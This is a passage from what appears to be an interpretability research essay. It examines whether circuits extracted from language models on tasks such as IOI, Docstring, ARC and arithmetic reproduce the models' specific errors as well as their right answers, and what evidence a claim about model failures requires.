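On Docstring, the gap between a circuit's agreement with the model on right answers and on errors can disappear. The EAP-IG circuit matches slightly more errors than right answers with averages, and 66.3% of each with activations from other prompts. Guessing among 14 names would match only about 7%, so the circuit reproduces many specific mistakes. But a gap can also be small because the circuit matches fewer right answers. Replacing the averages with activations from other prompts shrinks the 8-head circuit's gap from 41 points to 8, mainly because its agreement on right answers falls to 47.2%.

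Zhang and colleagues also tested EAP-IG circuits on six combinations of model and task from MIB. They left out addition and the colour questions, where the models made only seven and five errors. Gemma gets 237 of the 586 ARC-Challenge test questions wrong, and its circuits have a good CMD of 0.05. Yet the circuit with 1% of the edges matches 80.3% of Gemma's right answers but only 54.4% of its errors. Errors made up 38% of the prompts used to find the circuit, so they were not rare in the search.

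The performance requirement also limits the study of failures. Gemma's accuracy on ARC-Challenge is about 60%, so a 75% cut-off would exclude this pairing of model and task, which offers many errors to study.

### Errors near a tie

A model's errors may be cases where the wrong answer's logit is only slightly higher than the right one's. If the difference is 0.1, a small inaccuracy in the circuit can reverse the choice, so failing to match that error would provide little evidence about the mechanism.

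To test this, Zhang and colleagues paired each error with a right answer that the model gave by a margin within 0.1 logits of the error's. For Llama on ARC-Challenge, the circuit with 2% of the edges matches 80.0% of all right answers, but only 46.7% of the paired ones and 54.9% of the errors. So this circuit does worse when the model's margin is small, but no worse on errors than on right answers with similar margins. Pairing by margin also narrows several other gaps on ARC between right answers and errors, but for Gemma on ARC-Easy, gaps of 15 to 21 points remain in circuits with 5% to 20% of the edges.

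Close margins explain very little of why the 26-head circuit on IOI matches the model's right answers more often than its errors. Among prompts with matched margins, it matches 94.9% of right answers and 14.8% of errors. Random inaccuracies would reverse right and wrong answers about equally often, so the circuit must be leaving out something that pushes the model towards the wrong name on particular prompts. Its faithfulness of 0.956 means that its average preference for the right name is slightly weaker than the model's, so it can't just be exaggerating that preference everywhere.

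Rounding is another source of noise, because a processor can add the same numbers in a different order and get a slightly different total. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) compared three types of GPU running the same models. With ordinary 16-bit arithmetic, the gap between the two highest logits shifted by a median of 0.063 from one GPU to another. The top token changes only if the shift is large enough to reverse the gap. About 1% of positions had a gap below 0.1, which puts them at risk of such a change.

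With 32-bit arithmetic, the median shift fell below 0.0001. Zhang and colleagues used that precision for IOI and Docstring, so rounding probably explains at most a few of those errors.

### Adding the heads that produce the errors

Giving errors more weight in the search can improve a circuit's match to them. When Zhang and colleagues gave errors half the total weight in an ACDC search on IOI, the share of errors matched rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, but agreement on right answers fell from 98.7% to 91.0%. Across the 100,000 test prompts, that would mean matching about 245 more errors and about 7,600 fewer right answers.

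Adding missing parts worked much better. The researchers started from the 26-head circuit and considered 3,574 possible additions, each one attention head at one type of position in the sentence. They used gradients to pick promising candidates, measured the exact effect of each, and kept those that improved the circuit's match to the model's errors without losing many right answers. The final circuit has 63 additions, which make it more than three times the size of the original.

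On 26,000 new prompts, including 225 that the model got wrong, the larger circuit matched 75.1% of the model's errors, up from 14.2%. Agreement on right answers fell only from 99.34% to 98.93%. Because the circuit matched 137 more errors but 106 fewer right answers, overall agreement rose by just 0.12 points, so a researcher who looked only at that figure would hardly notice the change.

Two controls make it unlikely that the improvement comes from size or a general bias. Random additions with a similar structure matched between 17% and 41% of errors, with a median of 29%. Lowering the right name's score by a constant, chosen so that agreement on right answers fell to the same 98.93%, matched only 20.4% of errors. The larger circuit also did better on both errors and right answers when activations from individual sentences replaced the averages. However, the size of the drop in agreement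 on right answers is uncertain. In another sample of 5,200 prompts, it was 0.85 points, more than the 0.5 points the researchers had allowed in choosing the circuit.

They then traced how the additions cause the 137 newly matched errors. In most cases, the object in the sentence affects which name the model predicts. For example, a prompt may mention Sara and Courtney and end with "Courtney gave a bone to". Information about the bone changes the output of the S-Inhibition Heads, so the Name Mover Heads attend more to "Courtney" and copy the wrong name. When the researchers transferred only this change to the original circuit, it made the same mistake on 120 of the 137 prompts.

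They also replaced the information the added heads took from the object with information from a version of the same sentence about a "snack". This restored the right name on 107 prompts. When they held the S-Inhibition Heads' outputs fixed, 68 of those corrections disappeared, which means that much of the object's influence passes through these heads. The experiment doesn't show which property of the object matters. GPT-2 Small also often fails on sentences about "the keys", which is consistent with objects having an influence, although in those cases it was generating text freely rather than choosing between two names.

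In a second route, five heads in the first layer alter how later heads recognise the right name. Transferring that change alone reproduced 35 of the 137 errors. Both routes end in heads that Wang and colleagues had already identified. So their account of how the model succeeds can be largely right even though it omits information that sometimes makes those heads fail.

### Explaining right and wrong sums

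Researchers have explained in more detail how models get arithmetic right, and have also tested that explanation on wrong answers. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four language models complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They searched for circuits using only prompts the model completed correctly. The circuits had an average faithfulness of 0.96, but that score doesn't measure how well they account for wrong answers.

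Nikankin and colleagues base their "bag of heuristics" account on about 200 neurons in each middle and late layer of Llama-3 8B, which perform most of the model's arithmetic. Many of these neurons respond to a simple pattern in the numbers and raise the logits of answers that fit it. One responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180. For 226 − 68, it raises the logit of the right answer, 158, but also the logits of many wrong answers.

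They matched 91% of the important neurons to a recognisable heuristic and then removed one heuristic at a time. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 points from 95% on prompts to which the removed heuristic applied, and generally fell less on other prompts. This is good evidence that the heuristics contribute to correct answers.

To find out why the model fails, Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 right and 50 wrong answers. The wrong answers had more relevant neurons on average, but those neurons' total support for the correct answer was lower. Weak support therefore seems a better explanation than a shortage of heuristics that apply to the difficult sums, though both the difference and the sample were small.

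Weak support from the neurons for 158 can explain why the model doesn't answer 158, but not why it answers, say, 168. To explain that answer, a researcher would have to add up the neurons' support for every possible number and check whether the total is highest for the number the model gave.

A model's mistakes can also help decide between explanations that predict the same right answers. Nikankin and colleagues' account competes with the one in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, in which models add numbers as angles. If a model used a precise pattern repeating every 10 for the units digit and a less precise pattern for the size of the sum, its wrong answers should often be off by a multiple of 10.

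Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, made this kind of comparison with questions such as "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?" A model could convert both lengths to the same unit, or combine two crude cues: which number is larger and which unit is larger. The table shows how much of the variation in one Qwen model's preferences each explanation predicted. Close comparisons are those in which the lengths differ by a factor of less than about 1.6.

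| Explanation | All comparisons | Close comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Difference after conversion | 69% | 2% |
| Larger number and larger unit | 82% | 76% |

Both explanations do fairly well overall, but only the cues predict what the model does when the lengths are close, which is where it makes most of its errors. The cues also explain both successes and failures, because the model tends to be right when they agree and is less reliable when they conflict. Errors on difficult questions may therefore not be noise, since the model can clearly prefer the wrong length even when the two are nearly equal.

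Other arithmetic errors are systematic in kind but hard to predict individually. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) tested models from 2024 and 2025 on adding numbers of up to 100 digits. Most errors came from shifting one number relative to the other or mishandling a carry when a column added up to 9 or 10. The shifts were partly related to how the model splits numbers into tokens, while the carry errors looked mostly random and independent of one another. If a model had a 2% chance of error at each of 15 such columns (an invented rate), it would get every carry right in 0.98¹⁵ ≈ 74% of cases. A circuit might explain why errors are more likely in these columns without predicting which column the model will get wrong.

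There is also evidence that a model can partly represent the right answer while giving a wrong one. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) trained probes on a version of Gemma-2 2B as it added three-digit numbers. The model got about half of the sums in their data wrong, but the best probes identified the first digit of the correct sum more than 90% of the time. They suspect that the probes refine partial information that the model doesn't fully use. If so, a circuit could get sums right that the full model gets wrong, by leaving out whatever interferes with that information. Such a circuit would help show what the model is able to do, but it would omit the cause of the errors.

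### What a claim about failures needs

A circuit shouldn't have to reproduce an answer that changes with the type of GPU. The IOI errors are different, because many share a traceable cause and changing the object information can correct them. A circuit that correctly answers prompts the model gets wrong may still explain how GPT-2 Small succeeds, but it doesn't fully reproduce the model's behaviour. Researchers who aim to explain only successes should say so and still report how well the circuit matches the model's errors, so that nobody uses it to diagnose failures it doesn't reproduce.

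A claim about a model's failures must be based on real errors. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, found that wrong labels are widespread in popular benchmarks. If a question is mislabelled, a circuit could appear to reproduce the model's mistake when both gave the right answer.

The errors must also be reproducible. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran the same models with different batch sizes and different types and numbers of GPUs, always choosing the most probable token. For one reasoning model, accuracy on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across these set-ups with 16-bit arithmetic, and zero with 32-bit arithmetic. Long answers are especially likely to change because one changed token affects everything after it, but a single-token answer can also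 change if the top two tokens are almost equally probable. Researchers should therefore rerun the errors in 32-bit arithmetic with another batch size and, if possible, another GPU, and set aside those that change. They should also look for the same kind of error on new prompts, since one sentence may fail for reasons specific to it.

Measuring a circuit's agreement with the model's errors requires enough errors. With 884 errors, the 26-head circuit's 15.2% agreement has a margin of error of about 2.4 percentage points. Llama made 56 errors on MIB's subtraction test, so an agreement of 50% there would have a margin of about 13 points. With only five errors on the colour questions, an agreement figure would mean almost nothing.

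The circuit must then give the same wrong answer as the model, and researchers should compare its agreement on errors with its agreement on right answers that have similar margins. They should also check that a constant shift in the logits, or the same number of random additions, doesn't do as well. Even then, the circuit could reach the same wrong answer through a different mechanism. A causal explanation also needs evidence that changing the proposed cause in the full model corrects the errors on new prompts and leaves most right answers unchanged.
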